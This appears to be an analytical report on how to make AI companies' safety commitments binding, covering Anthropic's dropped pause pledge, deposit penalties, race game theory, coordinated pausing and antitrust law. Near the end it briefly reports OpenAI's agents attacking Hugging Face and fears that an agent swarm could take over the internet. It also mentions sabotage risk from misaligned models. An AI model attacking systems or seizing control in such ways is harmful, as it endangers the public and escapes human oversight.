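In November, Anthropic did pause, though no rule required it to. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The company also halted the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said the delay could go on if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

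A company can therefore hold back without having promised to. The episode is weaker evidence of what it would do under heavier pressure. Six weeks is short, Anthropic chose the moment, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The old promise was meant for a pause that might have lasted years while rivals caught up.

### Anthropic's reasons

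Anthropic's own explanation, given in the policy, is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops and the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, similarly told TIME, in remarks Gallagher quotes, that Anthropic could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

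Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he puts more weight on faults in the old design, though some goals had worked well. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain kinds of misuse without something like the policy, because a difficult but achievable public target got many busy teams to cooperate.

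The next level, by contrast, would have required protecting model weights from hostile states, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do that without stopping development, possibly for years. The threat of such a long stop gave the company a reason to underestimate its models' capabilities.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have worked as a warning. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show that a risk is either low or high. During that time, a pause would look like a false alarm, and some rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

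### The critics' case

Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. Investors cover the enormous cost of training and will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important the Midas Project has tracked, because current law does nothing to stop a company from weakening its commitments.

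The timing gives critics some support, because Anthropic removed the rule just as it was about to become burdensome. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell below the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that this was "becoming increasingly difficult" to establish. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a full case that it had reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. The decision about Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have caused the rewrite by itself, since Karnofsky had worked on the rewrite for a year. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

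GovAI's researchers began with a rather negative view and became more positive, mainly because of the new reports. They also think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it won't keep. However, they still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals.

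Both sides may be right about different questions. Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic would not have stopped for years while its rivals carried on. In that case, the rewrite showed that the pledge had never been binding in the sense used here. But governments, employees and customers had treated it as binding for more than two years, partly because Anthropic had advertised it that way. Their disappointment was most of the penalty for leaving. Some people lost trust in the company's promises, but it faced no fine or forfeit. Its revenue kept growing very quickly. Nobody can say how much faster it might have grown otherwise, but the commercial part of *X* looks small.

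### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 both make safeguards depend on other developers. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August 2026.

| | What triggers the clause | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it | Adjust its own safeguards for that type of risk | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
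| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt its own recommended protections | None of comparable detail |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections and poses a serious risk | Lower its own requirements | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |

As written, OpenAI's clause is the hardest of the three to abuse. It requires an announcement and evidence about a particular rival, and it limits how far OpenAI can relax its commitment. But OpenAI only has to do slightly more than the rival, which may be doing very little. Google DeepMind's wording would let it justify almost any departure, since some developer will always be doing less. In all three cases, the company that wants to relax the rule decides whether the condition is met.

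A clause that one careless rival can trigger also weakens as the industry grows. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. If those chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one does and the pledge lapses.

Anthropic reversed this condition in February 2026. It will now delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can contain the risk and it can't yet match them, or if it has a clear lead. Both the old and new rules require the most when every rival is careful, but they differ when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Under the old rule, it kept its high standard until it learned that a rival had fallen short. Now, unless it has a clear lead, it doesn't have to delay until it learns that every rival can contain the risk. Karnofsky considers it very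 hard to know what competitors have in place, so Anthropic is likely to be uncertain most of the time.

### Hostages

The companies lost little by leaving all these commitments because they had put up nothing they would forfeit. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discusses the old practice of exchanging hostages to make a promise believable. He also points out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because no one would lend money to a company that could not be sued.

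Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier who builds a special factory for one customer risks losing the investment if the customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a hostage, something the customer will lose if it cancels. The offer is also evidence that the customer doesn't expect to cancel, because customers who do will be less willing to make it.

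Williamson warns that the person holding a hostage may prefer to keep it. He suggests that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to invent a reason not to return her. The best hostage is precious to the giver and of little use to the holder. An AI company's model weights would be a poor hostage because anyone holding them could use or sell them, but money can work if the holder cannot keep it.

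### Experiments with costly exit

One worry about high exit penalties is that nobody will sign up. In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (2020), John Beshears and colleagues gave American adults money to divide between two accounts. One allowed withdrawals at any time. The other was randomly assigned to charge a 10% penalty for early withdrawals, charge a 20% penalty, or forbid them.

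When both accounts paid the same interest, the share of money that people locked away rose from roughly two-fifths with a 10% penalty for early withdrawal to more than half with a complete ban. When the restricted account paid slightly more interest, the size of the penalty made no clear difference. The researchers think some savers wanted a strict lock because they knew they might be tempted to withdraw early, while others were attracted by the interest and did not expect to need the money early.

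This is encouraging, but the savers were protecting their own future selves with money they had just received, while a company that signs a safety pledge mainly protects other people. The study is better evidence about a company whose leaders fear that their successors or investors will push it to abandon its pledge.

Companies worried that the others won't keep a commitment need a different arrangement. Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt modeled one mathematically in *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2009). Everyone is first asked to pay a deposit. If anyone refuses, the scheme does not start and the others get their money back. If everyone pays, each member recovers its deposit by contributing its share.

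Suppose the two racing companies in the first section each pay a deposit of 1.5, which they lose if they race. Racing alone then brings 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 from holding back together. If both race, each gets −0.5 instead of 1, less than the 0 from holding back alone. Each company therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Neither takes a risk by paying first, because it gets its deposit back if the other doesn't pay.

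In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013), Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested refundable deposits in the laboratory. Deposits large enough to outweigh the gain from free-riding raised cooperation substantially. An AI pledge would lack the laboratory's certainty about who had contributed and its referee, who always returned or kept the deposit as the rules required. Another weakness is that everyone must join, so a single refusal stops the scheme.

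An exit option can change which incentives work. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) had 144 people play a game in groups of six. In each round, a player could give up 10 points to provide 20 points to the rest of the group. Some players received a reward of 5 points for giving, others were fined 5 points for not giving, and the rest faced neither. The researchers deliberately set both amounts too low to make giving profitable. In half of the versions, players could also sit out a round without penalty.

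In Bravo and Squazzoni's experiment, fines raised cooperation more than rewards did when everyone had to play, but rewards had the stronger effect when players could sit out. The option to leave made little difference by itself, and without incentives people used it only about 1% of the time. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that a voluntary game with rewards led people to expect better behaviour from one another. Only 24 people played each version, and cooperation declined over time in all of them, so the result needs repeating.

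Rewards can discourage a company from leaving a commitment because it would lose them, whereas it can escape a fine by leaving. The EU's code of practice already works a little like this, since signatories get an easier way to show that they comply with the law. Faster government approvals or preference in public contracts would also give companies a reason to stay, and nobody would have to collect a penalty from those that left.

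### A deposit forfeited in rising shares

Suppose an AI company deposits $1 billion for three years. It loses 10% of the original sum the first time a panel finds a breach, 30% the second time and the remaining 60% the third time. It gets the balance back at the end of the term, but loses it if it leaves the pledge early. As before, the company gains $200 million each time it cuts its safety testing short. With evaluators inside the company, the chance of establishing a breach is 80%.

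| Findings so far | Lost at the next finding | Expected cost of the next breach | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $80 million | $1,000 million |
| One | $300 million | $240 million | $900 million |
| Two | $600 million | $480 million | $600 million |
| Three | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A company still gains $120 million on average from its first breach, if it considers only that breach. The first penalty step therefore suits late reports, and a company that skips safety tests should start at the second step or higher.

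If the company left with a clean record, it would lose its $1 billion deposit and gain $200 million per release, so it will stay if it expects four more releases in the three years and leave if it expects six. Fines are paid from the deposit, so the company has less to lose by leaving after each finding. After two findings, four expected releases are enough to make leaving worthwhile, and after three findings, it would lose nothing by leaving. The company should therefore have to refill the deposit after each finding or lose the rest. Refilling costs the company very little if it then behaves well, because it gets the money back.

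The AI company must not hold the deposit itself. American coal companies have to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, and regulators let some of the largest back that guarantee with little more than their own promise to pay. Three of these companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion of such guarantees outstanding. A bank could hold the AI company's deposit under terms the company can't cancel, and pay the company the interest.

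The forfeited money should go to someone with no influence over the verdict. If rivals received it, they would have a reason to make accusations, and a panel that kept it would have a reason to rule against the company. Giving it to a charity of the company's choice would weaken the penalty. The national treasury is probably the least bad recipient, provided that the government does not control the panel.

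The company could name one judge, a public agency could name another, and those two could choose a third. The evaluators would present the evidence but have no vote. The panel should decide within weeks, before the next release. Lawyers would have to draft the terms carefully, because American courts often refuse to enforce a contract clause that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it.

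No leading AI company has announced a deposit of this kind. The amount would need to grow with the company. Anthropic brought in $1 billion in revenue every five or six days in the third quarter of 2026.

### The risk of locking in a bad rule

A large deposit makes both good and bad rules harder to abandon. Anthropic's first policy contained several rules that did not work well. It required tests every three months, which Anthropic found led to rushed work, so the second version allowed six. The first version also required a numerical safety margin that nobody knew how to measure. Karnofsky suspects that its emphasis on protecting model weights drew effort away from duller security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack. If changing any of these rules had cost $1 billion, Anthropic might have kept them.

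Strict rules can also encourage people to follow the wording and ignore the purpose. Karnofsky thinks this happens when the employees who have to carry out a safeguard consider it unreasonable. He wants good policies to be hard to change for bad reasons, without making every policy hard to change.

Companies may also promise less when commitments are hard to leave or rewrite. Karnofsky writes that he would have argued for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known that people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. He helped design the first of these policies, so this is direct testimony, but he has an interest in defending the change. The savings experiment suggests the opposite effect for people who want to be firmly bound. Companies would probably agree to make a few promises they are sure about hard to leave, and refuse to do so for the rest.

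That tradeoff may be acceptable. A promise to let evaluators in, publish test results or obey a panel's verdict is unlikely to become harmful as technology changes, but a promise to use one particular test or security measure could become outdated within a year. So companies could put deposits behind the first kind and keep the second easy to revise.

### Ways to allow changes without making exit free

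The most direct answer is to require outside approval for any change that weakens a rule, while letting the company strengthen its rules whenever it likes. Suppose a company proposes ten weakening changes, of which six correct mistakes and four only save it trouble. A reviewer who judges correctly 80% of the time would approve about five of the six corrections and one of the other four changes. All ten would go through if the company could revise its rules freely, and none would if weakening changes were banned.

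AI companies have tried only weaker forms of this. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but the Trust cannot veto a change. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports and to request a review. Requiring the Trust's approval for changes that weaken the policy would be a small formal step. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's own structure, so approval by a public agency or an independent panel would be more convincing.

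A fixed term limits how long a bad rule can last. The company would accept a heavy penalty for leaving during, say, the first 18 months, and then renew the pledge, change it or let it lapse. The smokers' deposits had a six-month term. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023 meant them to last until regulation covered much the same issues, rather than for a fixed term. No leading AI developer has yet combined a fixed term with a penalty for leaving early. The main risk is that the term ends just when the company is most tempted to break the pledge, so the pledge should continue to cover any model whose training began before it expired.

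A company can also require itself to explain each change. Karnofsky recalls colleagues objecting to a proposed change in safeguards because the company would have to justify it in its next public report. The requirement has therefore worked at least once, and it takes almost no resources. It is least useful at the companies that most need it, because it depends on employees who would find a poor explanation embarrassing.

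## How competition between AI companies changes the penalty needed

The gain from breach, *G*, has been fixed in most of the calculations so far. An AI company's gain depends on what its rivals do, so a fine large enough to deter breach one month can be too small the next.

### The penalty with one company bound and with two

Suppose two companies have each promised to run a full set of safety tests and must decide whether to finish them or cut them short. The table gives one company's profit in millions of dollars, and the same figures apply to the other company.

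| | Rival finishes its tests | Rival cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company finishes its tests | 600 | 100 |
| Company cuts its tests | 800 | 400 |
| Gain from breach | 200 | 300 |

Without a penalty, both companies cut their tests and earn 400, although each would earn 600 if both finished.

If only one company faces a penalty, its rival will cut its tests whatever the bound company does. The bound company would then gain $300 million by cutting its own tests, so the expected penalty has to exceed that amount. If the chance of proving the breach is 50%, the fine must be more than $600 million. A fine that large would make the company keep its promise, but the company would earn $100 million while its rival earned $800 million. It would therefore pay up to $300 million to get out of the pledge.

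If both companies face the penalty, an expected cost slightly above 200 can be enough, which means a fine of just over $400 million. Each company then finishes its tests as long as it expects the other to. But if each expects the other to cheat, cheating brings in 300, and both race and risk the fine. Only above 300 is finishing the best choice whatever the rival does. Between 200 and 300, the outcome depends on trust. A company that puts the chance of its rival complying at *x* needs an expected penalty of at least

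200*x* + 300(1 − *x*)

The fine needed is 210 if the company is 90% sure that its rival will comply and 250 if it is 50% sure. Evaluators who can vouch for a rival's compliance therefore lower the fine needed, and they also make breaches easier to detect.

When AI companies compete, graduated sanctions can fail to stop one company's breach from leading to another's. Suppose the expected penalty is 210 for a first breach and 310 for any later one. If one company breaches through a misjudgment, its rival gains 300 by breaching too. The rival has a clean record, so its expected penalty is only 210, and it breaches. Once the enforcer has caught both companies, each faces an expected penalty of 310 for another breach, so both go back to finishing their tests. The schedule works eventually, but an expected first penalty above 300 would have stopped the second company from breaching at all.

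These results assume that a company loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. The opposite could be true if the first company to release a model wins most of the customers. Suppose that when only one company cuts its tests, it earns 1,000 and its careful rival still earns 300, with the other figures unchanged. A company then gains 400 by breaching its commitment if its rival is careful, but only 100 if its rival is careless.

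| Expected penalty needed | Falling behind hurts most | Getting ahead pays most |
|---|---|---|
| Only one company faces it | 300 | 100 |
| Both face it and trust each other to comply | 200 | 400 |
| Both face it, whatever each expects | 300 | 400 |

In the second case, binding the rival raises the penalty needed, because a company can gain more by cheating while its rival has stopped to test. AI companies mostly say they are in the first case, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. But companies have a reason to describe their situation as defensive, and nobody outside them has good figures for either case.

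### Race models with safety commitments

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and their colleagues have studied AI races with evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing well. In their basic model, from 2020, two companies race to build a very valuable system. In each round, a company either takes safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. A company that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

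In the main example, an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the prize is 10,000, and a safe company needs about 100 rounds to finish. The prize is so much larger than the income along the way that three ranges of disaster risk decide the outcome:

| Risk of disaster | What companies end up doing | What would earn them more overall |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
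| 33% to 78% | Skipping precautions | Taking precautions |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

For an unsafe speed *s*, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, the lower boundary is one third. Two unsafe companies then finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better as long as they lose everything less than a third of the time.

In the middle range, the model has the same structure as the first table above. At a risk of 60%, a safe company earns an average of 50 per round from the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company earns 60 against a safe rival and 30 against an unsafe one, so a company gains 10 by skipping precautions in the first case and 30 in the second.

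Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, gave the companies a pledge to sign before the race. It takes effect only if both sign, and only signatories can be punished. Companies can follow five strategies (the labels here are informal):

| Strategy | Signs the pledge | Takes precautions | Punishes a signatory that cheats |
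|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | If the rival signs too | Yes |
| Passive signatory | Yes | If the rival signs too | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Never | No |
| Open racer | No | Never | No |
| Careful outsider | No | Always | No |

Punishment slows down companies that cheat. In the main examples, it cuts their speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe company. It also slows the company that enforces it, by 0.3 in one version and by 1 in another, which stops that company completely. In a further version, an outside institution slows the cheating companies, and their rivals lose no speed.

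Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 companies that met in pairs and tended to copy the more successful strategies. When the risk was low, open racers took over and the pledge went unused. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, enforcers did best. When the risk was higher still, careful outsiders dominated, because a company that fears losing everything takes precautions without a pledge.

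The researchers compared the pledge with a rule under which companies punish any unsafe rival, whether or not it has promised anything. When punishment hurt its target a lot and the punisher little, this rule also suppressed risk-taking at low risk, where the companies would have earned more without precautions. The researchers call this over-regulation. When punishment hurt the punisher a lot, companies stayed unsafe across much of the middle range of risk under the general rule, and the pledge helped. At a risk of 60%, the pledge reduced unsafe behaviour for most combinations of how much punishment hurt the cheat and the punisher. At 75% and 90%, companies were mostly safe with or without it. An earlier paper from the group, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), used the same race to study punishments and rewards without a pledge.

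The pledge works in the middle range because enforcers skip safety precautions when competing with a rival that refuses to sign, so staying out brings no advantage. When punishing cheats greatly reduced the punisher's own payoff, some cheats survived. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results to punishment by rivals, and halving the institution's penalty made the middle range less safe.

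The model's main weakness is its assumption that a disaster ruins the company that caused it but harms nobody else, which is why a 30% risk can count as worth taking. If a disaster also harmed the public by ten times the value of the prize, the risk below which skipping precautions makes sense would fall from 33% to about 3%. Rules that look like over-regulation in the model could then be sensible, and a company's freedom to stay out of the pledge would be a serious defect.

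The model also assumes that everyone can see who has signed and who has cheated. Each company is either safe or unsafe throughout, which *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges is a simplification. The penalty is the same for every breach, so the results don't cover graduated sanctions. The companies also race in pairs. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more players, but a developer with five competitors builds one AI model to compete with all of them, so it cannot test carefully when racing the signatories and hastily when racing the one that refused to sign.

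### Coordinated pausing

A model in which signatories hold back only together resembles a proposal that the Centre for the Governance of AI published in September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
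3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, and it or an outside auditor investigates why the model failed. The developer then adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a company pause:

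| Version | Who checks | What a company risks by carrying on | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | A penalty set in the contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | Damages for breaking the audit contract | The auditor |
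| Legal duty | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the first version least and think the law should eventually require pausing. In the meantime, they favour the shared auditor as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Under a contract, a developer can choose to pay the penalty and keep working. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and making them large enough to prevent this. They also suggest that cloud providers could cut off computing power during a pause, which would make it difficult to continue even for a developer willing to pay the penalty.

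A developer loses much less by pausing when its rivals stop too, so coordinated pausing solves the problem of the careful company that stops alone. But it also means that one company's failure stops the others. If six developers each have a 5% chance of failing a test by mistake, there is a 26% chance that a false alarm stops all of them. Developers could also exploit the scheme. One that is behind might want a pause so it can catch up, and one that is ahead might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its rivals back. Alaga and Schuett would discourage this with transparent tests and whistleblower protection. They note that nobody has tried the scheme, so there is no empirical evidence of its benefits.

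### Calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would achieve little. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If a company means this, it gains nothing by racing careful rivals, and it needs proof of their restraint more than it needs a penalty. But while nobody expects the others to stop, a company can make this offer without expecting to have to slow down.

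In July, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI development. Employees have little reason to invent this pressure and some reason not to embarrass their employers, so their statement is better evidence than a chief executive's speech that the companies face a social dilemma. However, it doesn't show how much a company gains from racing.

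Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and called for slower progress. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now supported slowing down because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

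The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company all responded favourably that day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI immediately matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. The harder part of the plan, a common limit on the speed of progress, did not spread in the same way, and the four layers of control in the White House accord later that month do not include one. Two competitors can both admit evaluators without either falling behind, so their quick agreement to do so is weak evidence that they would also agree to slow down.

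In November, Amodei asked for legislated speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model until January. Smaller research projects would continue, and the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop further capabilities.

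The delay was a small test of what one company can achieve alone. Anthropic's rivals had no obligation to stop, and its own smaller projects continued, so the delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by less than the six weeks Anthropic gave up. That fits the argument the company made in June. But Anthropic may improve its security during those weeks, and other companies may follow its example.

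### Whether a slowdown would serve the leaders

Many critics see these calls as an attempt to protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing it down, and was preparing to go public. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned, as his personal opinion, that companies asking for both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law wanted barriers to "insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and a Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

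A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to keep companies in their current positions relative to each other. Amodei's September essay presents this as an advantage, since companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He responds to suspicion about motives by citing times when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. The November delay is a small, more recent example.

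The terms of a limit matter more than the leading companies' motives for supporting it. A limit that begins at a certain level of capability applies to the leader first, which gives others time to catch up. A requirement with a high fixed cost, such as a large compliance department, is hardest on newcomers. Leading companies that negotiate limits in private are more likely to agree on the second kind. Suspicion of their motives is therefore a better reason to have someone else write the rules than to have no rules.

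### What competition law allows

The calculations above suggest that rivals should agree on a penalty and enforce it together. That could be illegal in the United States and the EU, because agreeing to delay product releases is much like agreeing to supply less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule.

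Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it could bar its engineers from competing on price because cheap work would endanger the public. One of the lawyers and economists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Others in the group think courts can already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a cartel.

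Penalties make the legal problem worse. In the 1930s American dress designers formed a guild to stop shops from selling copies. The guild audited members' books, held its own trials and fined members who broke the rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the guild and objected that it had set itself up as a private government. An AI pledge with audits, a panel of competitors and rising fines would look uncomfortably similar, although its purpose would be easier to defend.

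On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in a federal court in California over the September statements, Huamani reports. They claim that the companies had agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules. Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, and the suit may fail. But American plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. In the first table, a joint pledge raises each company's payoff from 400 to 600, so an expected legal bill above 200 would keep both from signing.

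Companies can reduce the risk by making their commitments separately. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer promise to pause without discussing it with the others, and that an independent auditor report failed tests. They also warn against retaliating against developers that do not take part. That warning conflicts with the pledge that Han and colleagues modelled, which succeeds only because signatories race against those who refuse to sign. A company could still decide on its own to race, but a joint plan to punish outsiders would risk a lawsuit.

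Uncertainty about antitrust law may already discourage AI companies from cooperating. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may hinder joint work on unreleased models, where testing would be most useful.

Government involvement can take several forms, and they offer very different protection:

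- Officials can encourage an agreement informally. This provides almost none. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal employees had known of it and tacitly approved.
- The Department of Justice can review a plan and state whether it intends to challenge it. This reassures companies about the government but does not stop private plaintiffs.
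- Congress can grant an exemption, which would stop private suits too. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.
- A law can set the duty and the penalty itself. The companies then obey a rule instead of agreeing on one, and the antitrust problem largely disappears.

Most of the U.S. Chamber's experts wanted guidance from the agencies but opposed an antitrust exemption, partly because industries have long used safety as a pretext for keeping competitors out. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also think existing tools leave room for joint safety work. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin this work. An exemption is also politically unlikely. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world"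 in which he would support one.

Guidance is probably enough for sharing test results or agreeing on how to run an evaluation. It is much less likely to protect the fines for releasing a model too early that would make a pledge binding. Europe offers even less reassurance in advance. Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A law is therefore the safest way to penalize companies for developing too fast in both places, and it also binds companies that would have refused to sign a pledge.

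### Developers in other countries

A national law does not bind everyone either. If a foreign developer keeps racing, each domestic company is in the same position as the lone bound company in the first table. The expected penalty must then exceed 300 instead of 200 to make the company comply, and complying makes it fall behind. Its government may then relax the rule to protect the domestic industry. The Trump administration has openly said it wants American developers to stay ahead of China, and Trump rejected the September calls for regulation.

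In 2023, Alaga and Schuett considered this danger overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for Chinese companies to catch up, American export controls to limit the supply of advanced chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building the most capable language models. The third reason is much weaker now that companies such as Zhipu compete with the leading developers. The first two still hold to some extent, but they depend on the size of the lead. If domestic companies are six months ahead, a six-week pause uses up almost a quarter of that lead, and four such pauses use up nearly all of it unless the foreign developer slows down too.

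Governments can extend a rule abroad by making compliance a condition of selling in their markets. In the first table, a foreign developer gains 200 by cutting its tests while its rival finishes them. If failing to comply would shut it out of a market worth more than 200, it does better by finishing its tests too. The EU's AI Act works like this, because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. The threat is weaker against a developer that earns most of its money at home, and it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A model that anyone can download is also hard to keep out of a market.

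Governments would have to agree on a limit in those cases. Amodei wants the United States to seek such an agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls, and he has welcomed the two countries' plan for a hotline to report AI incidents. A hotline helps only after something has gone wrong. A limit on training would require each government to know what the other's developers were doing in their data centres, and neither has offered inspectors that kind of access.
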